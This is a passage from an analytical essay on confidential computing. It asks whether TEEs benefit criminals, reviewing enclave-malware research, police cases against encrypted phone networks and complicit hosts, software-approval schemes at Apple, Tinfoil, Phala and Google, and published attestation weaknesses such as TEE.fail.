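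Küçük, Moyle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: How Not to Architect Your Next-Generation TEE Malware?*, went further than Symantec. They list twelve claims that they consider misconceptions, including the following:

- Memory encryption will hide the malware.
- The malware will communicate independently.
- Enclaves will make it easier to manage ransomware's encryption keys.
- The malware will persist in the system.

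They then compare enclave malware with ordinary malware on eleven characteristics, such as persistence, privileges and the number of possible victims, and judge the enclave version weaker on every one. They conclude that enclaves give malware no new route of infection and do not make it stealthier.

Several of their reasons are strong. The file that starts an enclave is stored on disk, where anyone can inspect it. The operating system can see the enclave's traffic and its use of memory and processors, and can kill it. An enclave also stands out on a busy computer, where ordinary malware can blend in with other activity. Intel has dropped SGX from consumer chips, so malware that relied on it could infect few home computers. Defenders have also already had to learn to recognise malware by its behaviour, because ordinary malware encrypts or disguises itself in memory.

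Küçük and colleagues claim more about stealth than they show. They accept that an enclave can fetch malicious content after it starts and that security software cannot scan that content in memory, but they reply that detection does not require reading it. That is often true, but the enclave still hides information, even if defenders can sometimes manage without it. The eleven ratings are also the researchers' own judgements. They did not test how often antivirus products caught enclave malware.

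Work from 2025 on another kind of enclave gives more reason for doubt. Windows can use virtualization to isolate part of a program's memory from other programs and the kernel, so that they cannot read it. According to the abstract of a 2025 BlueHat IL conference talk, *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, this isolation can be very appealing to attackers. Ori David, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, presented ways of running malware in these enclaves at the DEF CON hacking conference on 8 August 2025. In *Virtualization-Based (In)security*, he says that the resulting malware can go completely undetected. Akamai says that the techniques got around common security measures. David's work does not directly refute the 2022 review, which was about SGX, but it casts doubt on "no added stealth" as a general rule about enclaves. However, it is laboratory work, and it concerns malware on a victim's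 computer.

### From infected computers to rented ones

On an infected computer, the owner wants to find the malware, and the attacker wants something the owner has. On a rented confidential machine, the offender is the tenant and controls the operating system. His victims are elsewhere, and only the host might look for him. The table lists the main reasons Küçük and colleagues give for thinking enclaves a poor choice for malware, and shows whether each still holds when the offender rents the machine.

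| Reason | Infected computer | Rented confidential machine | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can inspect the starting file | It lies on the owner's disk | The host can read the initial image, but not software that arrives later in encrypted form | Partly |
| The malware must leave the enclave to do harm | The files it wants are outside | The offender's data and whole operating system are inside | No |
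| Outsiders can see traffic and resource use | The owner's security software sees them | The host sees them | Yes |
| Few machines have the hardware | SGX is missing from new consumer chips | The offender chooses a machine that has it | No |
| Another program has to start the enclave | The malware is often inactive | The machine runs for as long as the tenant pays | No |
| Someone else can stop it | The operating system kills the enclave | The host ends the tenancy | Yes |

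The reasons that still hold concern traffic and the power to switch the machine off. They matter most against an offender who attacks outsiders and much less against one who keeps records, keys or plans on the machine.

Küçük and colleagues briefly consider rented servers. They argue that SGX makes no difference there, because a tenant can already run any software and the cloud company can only watch the traffic and respond to complaints. That fits routine practice at a host like OVHcloud, but it leaves out targeted police operations like the one against Sky ECC. They also mention a tenant who uses an enclave to plan crimes, and see no immediate benefit to him because he would need a live connection to it. But the host would learn only that there was a connection, and nothing about the plans.

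They were also writing about SGX, and confidential virtual machines remove most of the restrictions on its enclaves. Küçük and colleagues had already warned that an enclave with a full operating system inside "may simply recreate the untrusted world and its problems again". The conclusion about SGX is therefore reasonable for malware on personal computers, but it is weak evidence that rented confidential machines give offenders no benefit. None of these studies ran a simulated criminal service on a rented confidential machine and asked a host to find it.

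### Encrypted phones and complicit hosts

Police have much more experience with two older ways of keeping secrets from investigators. One is the specialised phone network, such as Sky ECC or EncroChat. The other is the complicit hosting company. The best-known German example is CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach whose customers included online drug markets. The table also covers three services whose closure in 2025 Europol describes.

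| Case | Size | Result | How police got in, or what they seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat, encrypted phones | About 60,000 users | 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023 | Put an implant on the phones |
| Sky ECC, encrypted phones | About 170,000 users | 2,961 suspects in Belgium alone | Tapped the servers, copied one server's memory and then decrypted messages in transit |
| CyberBunker, complicit host | Hundreds of servers | Eight people convicted in 2021 | Raided the building in 2019 |
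| Archetyp, drug market | Over 600,000 users and at least €250 million in sales | Administrator arrested in Barcelona | Acted against people and infrastructure in five countries |
| Kidflix, platform for child abuse videos | 1.8 million registered users | About 1,400 suspects identified, 79 of them arrested | Seized a server in the Netherlands |
| Cryptomixer, service for disguising Bitcoin payments | Over €1.3 billion since 2016 | Over €25 million in cryptocurrency confiscated | Seized three servers and over 12 terabytes of data |

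These cases show that very large numbers of offenders will use, and often pay for, services that promise secrecy. They are weaker evidence about confidential computing, because encrypted server memory would have changed the outcome in few of them.

Confidential computing would not have protected EncroChat's users from an implant on their phones, which could read messages before the phone encrypted them or after it decrypted them. CyberBunker's customers had picked their host because it was on their side, so the threat they faced was a police raid. In a raid, confidential computing adds to the protection of ordinary disk encryption only if police copy the memory of a machine that is still running.

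Europol does not say how much of the data seized from the three services closed in 2025 was readable, or which evidence led to the suspects. If the operators had left their disks unencrypted, a TEE would not have protected the data on them. Sky ECC is the only one of the six cases in which investigators are known to have tried to get the keys they needed from a running server's memory.

Customers of the phone networks did not need to understand cryptography, because they bought a finished product from a seller who claimed to have handled it. If confidential computing spreads among criminals, it will probably do so in the same way, through a few sellers who package it rather than through thousands of offenders who learn to check attestations. Such a seller would also be a valuable target, since whoever breaks into one service may reach all of its customers.

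### How much the lack of cases proves

All six of those services came to light because police succeeded against them. The cybercrime assessment has a similar bias, since Europol bases it mainly on intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025. A criminal use of TEEs becomes public only if police examine the server, somebody recognises the technology, and somebody publishes the fact.

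Suppose, purely for illustration, that police examine the servers of 10% of the operations that use TEEs. In 20% of those, an investigator recognises the TEE. In the others, the file perhaps says only that the server was encrypted, or the police solved the case from a phone and never needed to know. Half of the recognised cases then reach a public report. The chance $d$ that any one operation becomes a known case is

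$$d = 0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.01$$

If there are $K$ such operations, and police find each one independently of the others, the chance that the public hears of none is

$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-d)^K$$

With 100 criminal operations on confidential machines, the probability that none appears in the public record is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against there being 100 operations, but not strong evidence. Someone who initially thought 100 operations and none equally likely should still give 100 operations a probability of about 27% after learning that there are no known cases ($0.37/1.37$).

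The result depends heavily on $d$:

| Chance that one operation becomes a known case | Chance of no known case if 100 operations exist | Largest number of operations that would leave at least a 5% chance of no known case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 28 |
| 1% | 37% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | About 3,000 |

Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. If 12 of them kept their keys on confidential machines and $d$ were 1%, the chance of no public case would be 89%.

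Nobody knows the true value of $d$, and there are reasons to set it higher and reasons to set it lower. Europol says closed ransomware groups, which host much of their own infrastructure and communicate privately, are harder to identify because they leave fewer traces in seized or leaked data. Administrators of illegal markets increasingly plan coordinated deletions, which make seized devices harder to analyse. The people best able to use a TEE properly are probably also those police catch least often.

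On the other hand, a cloud company's rental records should show that a customer chose a confidential machine, and investigators who copied its memory and got only scrambled data would presumably ask why. Widespread use would also leave traces outside the servers. Europol reports that extremists share instructions on operational and online security, and criminal forums offer tutorials. If thousands of offenders were using TEEs, some of those guides would probably recommend them, and police who read the guides would notice. Widespread use is therefore unlikely even if police rarely examine the machines, but use by a few dozen careful groups would be much harder to rule out.

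The calculation is also too reassuring because it assumes that each operation is discovered independently. Suppose that all 100 operations buy from one seller, who runs the confidential machines for them and has a 1% chance of becoming a known case. If police find the seller, they learn about every operation. Otherwise they learn about none, so the chance that no case becomes known is 99% instead of 37%.

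Cloud companies could produce better evidence without reading customers' memory. They know which customers rent confidential machines, and they receive complaints from victims about attacks, fraud and illegal content. If they published the number of upheld complaints per thousand confidential machines and per thousand ordinary ones, outsiders could see whether offenders who attract complaints favour confidential machines. The figures would miss offenders whose activity can't be seen from outside the machine, but they would not depend on an investigator recognising a TEE.

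## Software approval as the providers' main answer

The providers' main answer to the worry about misuse is that nobody may need to read a tenant's memory if someone trustworthy has already examined the tenant's program and found it harmless. A host that cannot read the memory can still learn which program the tenant started, because the chip signs a report of the program's measurement. This answer combines three steps that people often treat as one.

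Attestation reports what software is running, approval is the decision that the software is acceptable, and enforcement blocks anything that has not been approved. Each can exist without the others. A genuine chip will attest to a server that stores stolen passwords, and a key service can enforce a list of hashes for software that nobody has reviewed. Google's *Technology dependencies*, part of the documentation for its Encrypted Zone platform, states that a TEE alone does not control how a workload behaves or what it sends over the network.

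Judging the software has always been the hard part. Millions of laptops and servers contain a TPM, an older security chip that measures the software a computer starts. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, these chips never had the broad effect their designers hoped for, because nobody built a system to distribute and maintain the correct measurements. Without one, people could find out what software had started but not whether it was good. The blog also cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of IT leaders said checking attestations was their top difficulty in adopting confidential computing.

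### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the approval argument needs all of the following:

1. The hardware reports truthfully.
2. The report covers everything that matters.
3. Someone competent has judged the software harmless.
4. Unapproved software gets no keys, no data or no machine.
5. Nobody can turn approved software to harm.

If all five premises hold, confidential machines do only harmless work and criminals gain nothing from their opacity. The first two premises concern the proof itself, and both sometimes fail. Even a perfect proof would not establish the other three.

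The third premise depends on what "harmless" means. Apple, for example, describes all five of its core requirements for Private Cloud Compute in terms of protecting users' data. The outside reviews have the same focus. Apple (2026) published an Ernst & Young report that applies criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality to how Apple prepares the system's servers. In November 2025 the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute for ways private data could leak, such as through crash reports and outgoing connections, and noted gaps in its coverage of some components.

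These reviewers check whether the software could harm its user. To address misuse, someone would have to check whether the user could harm other people with the software. A chat server that leaks nothing would easily pass the first kind of review but might do very badly in the second.

### Who approves

The approver differs from one arrangement to another, and so does the approver's motive.

| Arrangement | Who approves | What the approver wants to protect |
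|---|---|---|
| Open rental | The tenant alone | The tenant's own data and program |
| Published service | The service operator, with a public log for outsiders to examine | The users' data and the operator's reputation |
| Shared analysis | Every data owner | Each owner's data, against the other participants |
| Blockchain-governed hosting | Whoever controls the application's smart contract, either one person or a set of signers | The application's keys |

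In open rental, attestation lets workload owners verify the initial state of their own workload (Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues, 2025). A criminal tenant therefore approves their own program.

For example, Tinfoil, a company that sells AI services and rented machines in TEEs, announced that customers could run any Docker image (a program packaged with the files it needs) in an enclave with up to eight of Nvidia's H200 or B200 AI chips (Tinfoil, 2026). According to Tinfoil's *Overview*, the customer has to publish a configuration file that identifies the image by its hash, but can keep the source code and the image private. An automated process in the customer's own public repository then computes the measurement, signs it and publishes the release.

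A public log can therefore hold a correct, signed record of a program that nobody except the tenant has seen. The tenant's customers can use the record to confirm that the program hasn't changed, but not to find out what it does. Tinfoil does ask customers to contact it before it enables AI chips for their organisation, which gives it a chance to check the customer, though not the software.

Approvers have the strongest motive to check the software in shared analysis, because each data owner stands to lose if the program leaks its data. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a further separation of roles, in which the program's author has no access to the data or the results. In Microsoft's *Confidential clean rooms*, the system verifies that the relevant participants have approved a query before running it, and keeps an audit trail that is hard to tamper with. But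 people outside the arrangement have no say in the approval. If two fraud gangs pooled their stolen customer lists to find victims who appear on both, the gangs would be the data owners, and both would approve.

### Apple's public log

Private Cloud Compute has the strictest controls of the published services described here. A release goes through four steps:

1. Apple enters the measurements of all the release's code in its transparency log.
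2. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. Nobody can add to the approved code while the server is running, and the system stops programs from generating new code as they go.
3. When a phone needs a larger model, Apple's load balancer offers it a small group of servers.
4. The phone compares the servers' attested measurements with the log, and encrypts its request only for servers that match a logged release.

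Apple's servers therefore won't run unapproved software, and the phone won't send it data. Apple also left out general-purpose logging and the remote shells that administrators normally use to log in and type commands.

A criminal can't run a phishing site or a control server on this system, because users can only send requests to Apple's own software. This limits misuse, but the limit comes from Apple's choice to offer a fixed service, and an ordinary AI service without a TEE has the same limit. Attestation lets users confirm that Apple has kept its promises to them.

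Phones could also accept a release for weeks before outside researchers can examine it. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. Most of the published software is compiled, with source code for only some of the security-critical parts.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary by a security company, objected that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple's 2026 expansion into Google's data centres partly addresses this objection. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. Apple still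 controls the software, and its devices trust only releases that it has cryptographically approved.

### Tinfoil's builds and connection checks

Tinfoil, which runs an AI service, publishes more of its software than Apple does. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes the steps from build to launch. Engineers write a configuration file that identifies the virtual machine image, the server program and the model's weights, and put it in a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. GitHub's machines calculate the expected measurements and record them with a signature in Sigstore, a public log.

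When the enclave starts, its software checks that the configuration file matches a hash included in the hardware measurement. The model's weights load after the processor takes that measurement, so the operating system checks them instead. It compares every block it reads with a fingerprint in the configuration file and rejects any block that doesn't match.

The last check happens on the user's side, where Tinfoil's connection software runs the usual attestation checks with Sigstore's entry as the expected measurement. If any check fails, the software sends nothing. Requests first reach a router, which runs in its own enclave and passes them to the right model. Tinfoil compiles the list of trusted repositories into the router's measured code, so the company can't secretly send users' requests to a different model.

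Tinfoil acknowledges that the log proves which program GitHub built, but does not by itself prove that the program matches the published source. To address this, Tinfoil makes its virtual machine image reproducible, so an auditor who builds it from the same source gets exactly the same bytes. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to the dstack software that Phala uses, calls reproducible builds ideal but often impractical for complex applications. As an alternative, it proposes building the program inside an attested TEE, so that the measurements also cover how the TEE fetched and compiled the code. With either method, a reviewer can identify the right source code but still has to read it.

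All of this protects the user, who can choose to ignore it. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* notes that customers can connect directly, without its software, and that the connection then skips the checks. An offender who skips them can still use the model. The company also says that it doesn't moderate requests sent through its programming interface, though its consumer chat product has automated abuse checks. Even if the software behind the interface is exactly what Tinfoil published, nobody has approved the requests people send to it.

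### Phala's signers

Many hosts require users to trust whoever runs the key service. As Lit Protocol's *On-Chain KMS* points out, the provider's own system would normally decide which machines get keys. Phala, which rents out confidential machines, lets customers put that decision in a smart contract on a public blockchain.

Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes the check. Each application has a contract that lists approved application hashes and approved machines. The hash covers the application's whole manifest, including its start-up scripts and the names of the settings it may read. When a machine starts, it records the hash and sends a hardware report to the key service. The service verifies the report against Intel's certificates and releases the keys only if the contract lists both the application and the machine. An audit by zkSecurity confirms that the operating system records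 the application's hash before it generates or receives keys.

At first, the only approver is the person who deployed the application. That person can hand control to a multisig, a blockchain wallet that acts only when enough of its owners sign. Phala's *Multisig governance* divides an update into three stages:

- **Prepare:** the operator submits the new manifest, and Phala computes its hash. The old version keeps running.
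- **Approve:** the signers add the hash to the contract.
- **Commit:** Phala confirms that the hash is on the blockchain and restarts the machine with the new version.

For important applications, Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers from at least two organisations, approval by two-thirds of them, and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a change takes effect. Customers supply their own signers. Phala warns that a common signing tool does not check whether the hash matches anything meaningful.

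Lit Protocol, a company that uses Phala's key service, lets any two of its four signers approve a release, according to its *Upgrade governance*. That is below the two-thirds Phala recommends, and the change takes effect without a delay. However, Lit asks its signers to check each release properly before they approve it, by confirming that it comes from reviewed code, recomputing the hash themselves and reading the changes since the last version. Old releases stay approved until the signers remove them.

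Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* considers a deployer who secretly alters an application after launch, and names colluding signers as a remaining risk. Multisig approval is meant to prevent unauthorised changes, so if the application was criminal from the start and all its signers belong to the gang, the system protects it as designed. This helps the gang, because neither Phala nor a single disloyal signer, such as one working with the police, can introduce a new program without the other signers' approval and obtain the application's keys.

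### Google's limits on closed code

Software that its owner won't publish is a problem for all these designs. Google's Encrypted Zone is meant to make such software safe without showing it to anyone. Outsiders judge a smaller, open-source program that controls what goes in and out, rather than the whole program.

Google's *System overview* calls this controlling program the enforcer. It runs in the TEE and starts the other programs in separate containers. A closed-source container, which Google calls an opaque isolate, has no direct network access and must send everything through the enforcer. A published configuration file, the manifest, lists the permitted connections and the kinds of data they may carry. Suppose the closed program is an AI model that receives a user's private question. The enforcer lets the answer out if it is encrypted to that user. Otherwise, the answer must pass through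 a "ratified" container, which has permission to release certain data and whose code outsiders must be able to verify.

Publishers record their signed endorsements of the enforcer and the ratified containers in an append-only log. A server gets the certificate it needs to join the network only after passing several checks, one of which compares its attested hashes with those endorsements. Google's *Encrypted Zone* advertises having less code to audit as a benefit. Google's earlier *Don't Trust, Verify* describes a predecessor of the idea, an open-source sandbox that stops closed code from keeping logs, storing data or opening network connections.

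Google also acknowledges that a closed program could hide private data in its performance statistics, so the enforcer currently allows only listed names and attributes in those statistics. Google's *Future directions* discusses how to stop one user's data from reaching another through a program that serves both. The traditional solution is to restart the program after every request, which is slow. Google proposes restoring a clean copy of the program's memory instead.

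Of the four designs, this one could do the most to prevent misuse, although Google built it for privacy. A program that can't open its own connections can't flood a website or scan for vulnerable computers, whatever its code contains. But the enforcer protects the user's data from the program, so if a fraudster asks for something harmful and the model provides it, the encrypted answer still goes back to him, as the policy requires.

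### Keys, data or machines

The fourth premise treats three kinds of refusal as interchangeable. They are nearly interchangeable when the aim is to protect data, as in the earlier example of the clinic. ANSSI advises customers to tie decryption to attestation cryptographically.

A criminal tenant, however, brings his own data and keys. He can build a program, add its measurement to his own list of approved programs, and get everything he needs from his own key service. Other people's phones and key services can refuse his program, but that affects him only if he wants their data. To stop him, the host would have to refuse to run the program at all.

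Some hosts allow only approved software in their own services. Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed, and Google says that only attested workloads run on the trusted servers of Private AI Compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no list of approved software for the ordinary confidential machines they rent out, and Tinfoil has none for its containers. If one host did adopt a list, offenders would move to another.

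Blocking unapproved software also depends on customers writing their access rules correctly. In a July 2025 audit of Confidential Space, NCC Group (2025) found that customers who omit one condition from their rules could let a program on a debug image reach their data on Amazon's cloud. Google had documented the condition, but NCC Group thought some readers would miss its importance.

### One list, three images

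To test the fifth premise, suppose a cloud company ends open rental and refuses to start anything except three approved images. The hardware works perfectly.

| Image | Measurement | What users supply after launch |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed statistics program | 3a91 | A customer list and a place name |
| A general-purpose operating system | 5d07 | Commands and any programs they like |
| A language-model server | c26e | Written requests |

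Let $A$ be an approved image and $X$ the set of everything that users can feed into it after launch. The things they can make it do are

$$B(A) = \{A(x) : x \in X\}$$

The measurement identifies $A$ and is the same for every input $x$. Approval therefore prevents harm only if the approver can be confident that nothing in $B(A)$ is seriously harmful.

**The statistics program** resembles one in Google's tutorial that counts a bank's customers in particular places. Given a list of a million people, it returns a whole number between zero and a million. That is about 20 bits of information, or less than three characters of ordinary text. A fraudster with a stolen list could use the program to learn how many of his victims live in Leeds, but not to store plans, send messages or attack anyone. The approver can read all the code and describe every possible result, so approval tightly limits what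 this image can be used for.

A program's output matters more than its size. The tutorial's other program finds the customers that two banks have in common. If someone at one bank submitted a list of 10,000 strangers, the program would reveal which of them use the other bank, which would be useful for sending fake bank emails. The other bank would have to control which lists the program accepts and how often it runs.

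Approving the operating system removes most of this protection. Suppose the fraudster alters the statistics program so that it copies the whole customer list to an outside address. The altered image has a new measurement, f418, and the cloud company refuses to start it. He then starts the approved operating system, 5d07, copies the altered program onto it through an encrypted connection and runs it there. The measurement is still 5d07. The host has verified that the kernel is genuine, but with this one permissive image on the list, $B(A)$ includes almost anything a computer can do, however strict the other entries are.

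Phala divides software approval between itself and its customers. It approves the operating-system images through a wallet that requires two of three signatures, and each customer approves the application that runs on top. This protects customers from a doctored operating system, but it was not designed to help Phala determine whether their applications are lawful.

An approver can restrict an operating system by removing the remote shell and refusing any program without a signature, much as Apple did. But the system is then no longer general-purpose, and somebody has to review every program tenants want to add.

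**The language-model server** falls in between. The fraudster can't install programs on it, and if the approval covers the weights, as Tinfoil's does, he can't replace the model with one that has had its refusals removed. But he can ask for a thousand convincing fake bank letters, and whether he gets them depends on how the model responds and on any filters in the image. The approver can't predict the response by reading the server's code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and has to test the model with as many requests as is practical.

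The approval also has to cover any tools the model can use. If a server only returns text, the fraudster has to send the letters himself, from somewhere that victims and investigators may be able to trace. A server that can run code and open network connections is much closer to 5d07.

### The approver as gatekeeper

The fourth premise would be true for open rental only if someone had the power to refuse tenants' software, and whoever had that power could refuse lawful software too. A cloud company might reject a competitor's product. A government might press it to reject a tool that journalists use to protect their sources. Tenants with valuable code would have to show it to the approver, even though keeping it secret may be why they wanted a TEE. Tenants who already fear subpoenas would also have to worry that the approver could receive one.

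Approval also delays repairs. Phala says that with a multisig, fixing a broken release takes minutes to hours instead of seconds. If the customer has added a compulsory delay, it applies even when the signers want to withdraw a release they know is vulnerable.

Defenders of approval can reply that most existing gatekeepers have narrow powers. Apple decides what runs on its own service, and a developer who dislikes the decision can rent a machine elsewhere. Where broader approval is necessary, several organisations could share the decision, as Phala recommends, and record it in public. This helps against secret favours, but today's transparency logs list only accepted software. A fair system would also have to publish refusals with reasons and provide a way to appeal.

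Lit offers a more complete solution. Customers who host its software themselves can appoint their own signers, keep a version they have reviewed for as long as they like, and ignore Lit's updates. But a criminal could do the same, and could decline any update that added an abuse check. The central difficulty with approval as a defence against misuse is that lawful tenants are safest from an overbearing approver when they can choose their own, but allowing that choice also removes the limit on offenders.

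In a compromise based on Google's enforcer, a host could let tenants keep their code private and approve only the network connections their programs may make. This would barely affect a hospital that exchanges data with three known laboratories, but it would prevent a tenant from using the machine to attack thousands of strangers. It would seriously burden lawful tenants who need to reach the whole internet, such as search engines and security researchers, and it would not stop an offender who only wants somewhere to keep records. Still, a host can judge a list of connections far more easily than a program it isn't allowed to read.

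## When the proof of approved software is incomplete or false

A host that approves tenants' programs, or just their network connections, still needs to know that the approved version is the one running. It learns this from the attestation, which is good evidence only if the measurement covers everything that determines how the machine behaves and nobody can forge the report. Security researchers have found both incomplete measurements and forgeable reports in real products.

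### Settings that arrive after the measurement

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built a service called Private Processing that summarises users' messages with AI without letting Meta read them. The service runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, with Nvidia H100s attached. Before the launch, Meta hired the consultancy Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses that a dishonest Meta employee could exploit, and gave it the service's source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them of high severity.

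In the clinic example, the altered settings file was part of the image, so the measurement changed. But Meta's machines read some of their settings from a separate disk that the host supplied at start-up. An employee with access to the host could have changed a file on that disk to make the machine load a malicious program, and WhatsApp's check would still have passed. The host also supplied the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. False tables could have exposed the protected memory, again without changing the measurement.

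Gaps like these enlarge the set of things an approved image can do. Let $x$ be what users send to image $A$, as before, and let $u$ be everything else that reaches the image unmeasured. The set becomes

$$B(A) = \{A(x,u) : x \in X,\ u \in U\}$$

A developer can shrink this set by moving an item from $u$ into the measured image, or by restricting the values that $u$ may take. Meta did both. The measurement now includes the expected hash of the hardware tables, and the start-up software checks the tables against it. The settings file is still unmeasured, but the machine accepts only a fixed list of settings, and each value is limited to 50 characters, which must be letters, digits or simple punctuation marks.

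The consultants also found that the machines did not check the attestations of their Nvidia chips, a flaw Meta corrected. In a separate audit, NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces that a compromised host could have used to extract data, according to Heise's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to treat all unmeasured data as potentially hostile, and expects other TEE products to have similar flaws.

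In cases of misuse, the tenant rather than the host may exploit unmeasured data. Suppose the approved statistics program, 3a91, loads optional add-ons from an unmeasured folder. A fraudster could put his own code in that folder without changing the program, and the host would still see 3a91. An approver therefore has to review both the image and how it treats files that arrive later.

Basic measurements often cover very little of a machine's software. According to *SoK*, the 2025 survey of confidential machines in public clouds, AMD's launch measurement typically includes only the virtual machine's firmware. An additional feature, measured direct boot, extends it to the kernel, its options and the start-up files. Intel's chips keep one measurement of the initial state and four more that software can extend as the machine starts and runs. The four extra measurements help only if the software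 fills them in and somebody checks them.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the chain of checks Meta now uses. AMD's measurement covers everything up to the start-up files, which contain a hash of the rest of the operating system. Software in the operating system then checks each application and attaches proof that the application is in a log run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Programs that load late therefore still appear in the attestation.

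The log also has entries for the AI models and their standing instructions, but Meta keeps the contents of both private. An approver worried about misuse may need to examine the model more than any other part.

Approved software can also become unsafe when someone finds a flaw in it. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours. Its approvals also expire, and the approval for the basic machine image lasts a few weeks. A dishonest host could try to keep an expired image in use by giving the machine the wrong time. Meta's machines now get the time from an authenticated network source and track it with a counter in the AMD chip that the host cannot influence.

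By August 2025, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed. The consultants rated none of those eight above low severity, but two of the partly fixed problems were of high severity. Outsiders still could not rebuild the images from source code, and WhatsApp's check did not fully establish that a machine belonged to Meta. Trail of Bits is therefore a little generous in writing that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

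### Genuine signatures on false reports

Even a genuine report can be misleading if it is old. WhatsApp originally accepted attestations that contained no fresh random value from the user's phone, so anyone who broke into a protected machine once could have kept using its report and key. The app also accepted the firmware version given in the report without checking it against AMD's certificate, although compromised firmware can falsify that version. Meta fixed both problems.

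An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can forge the report used to prove which software is running. On 28 October 2025, AMD and Intel responded to TEE.fail, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company. It requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup built with second-hand parts for under $1,000. According to an account in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes three minutes.

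On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers extracted keys that let them sign any attestation. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads that passed the checks without any TEE protection. Their targets included dstack, the software that Phala uses. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. This is a serious loss of secrecy, but it does not by itself let anyone forge AMD's reports.

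The manufacturers didn't offer a repair. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope and lists three recent generations of Intel server processors as affected. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Intel's older design for personal computers had stronger protection but covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version gave up some of that protection to cover up to a terabyte.

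The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose operator the customer trusts, but much harder to defend when the customer wants protection from the operator. Even the Confidential Computing Consortium counts people with physical access among those a TEE can exclude, and many blockchain projects accept any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of who runs it or where.

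Shen and Qin (2026) weaken the defence that forgery requires opening a server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, they recovered the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Their attacker controls the host's software and firmware, which is the kind of attacker AMD's design is meant to resist. An attacker can derive the keys for every firmware version from this secret, so installing an update does not make the chip's reports trustworthy again.

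Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD had disclosed the flaw behind the first part in 2021, but without technical details. Shen and Qin's result applies to Milan, AMD's first processor generation with SEV-SNP, and they did not show that the attack works on later chips. Hess and colleagues had already recommended that Meta use only newer processors, because other researchers had extracted Milan's keys by physical means.

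### The manufacturer's keys

All of these checks depend on a few keys that the chip makers hold. WhatsApp's app, for example, has AMD's root key built into it. If someone stole or misused that key, the app would accept false machines as genuine. Hess and colleagues excluded this possibility from their review, along with the possibility that a manufacturer might plant a weakness.

Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from together issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. The two could then add the fake TEE to a network, possibly without anyone noticing, though this would not necessarily let them read the data in a TEE already running. Requiring attestations from two independent manufacturers, as Apple does for some components, makes collusion harder. This requirement helps less if the same person has physical access to both manufacturers'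 chips.

### Who holds the machine

An ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software, but not the chip's owner or location. When Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp, the app would have accepted a valid report from any suitable AMD processor, whoever owned it. Keys extracted from some AMD chips were already freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips.

Meta now records in Cloudflare's log the certificate of each processor it uses. Hess and colleagues call this a partial fix, because outsiders can see the list but cannot confirm where the processors are or whether anyone has tampered with them.

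Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a fuller check that links a machine to a known operator:

1. The operator reads the processor's unique identifier from data that the manufacturer has signed.
2. The operator issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. The user verifies the ordinary attestation, then compares its identifier with the one in the operator's certificate.
4. If the operator sells the machine or suspects tampering, it withdraws the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

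A key stolen from a chip elsewhere fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip's identifier. The extra step took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, so it is fast enough to use.

Several rival approaches exist. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking the TEE to a TPM, an older kind of security chip, and having the cloud company certify it. A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. The table draws on Sakurai's comparison and, for AMD's scheme, on the WhatsApp audit.

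| Approach | Who certifies the machine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | Covers only AMD chips; one compromised chip could leak the key |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel chips |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's weaknesses and a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds |
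| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Needs costly checks, such as visits by witnesses |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs machines | Users must trust that organisation's physical security |

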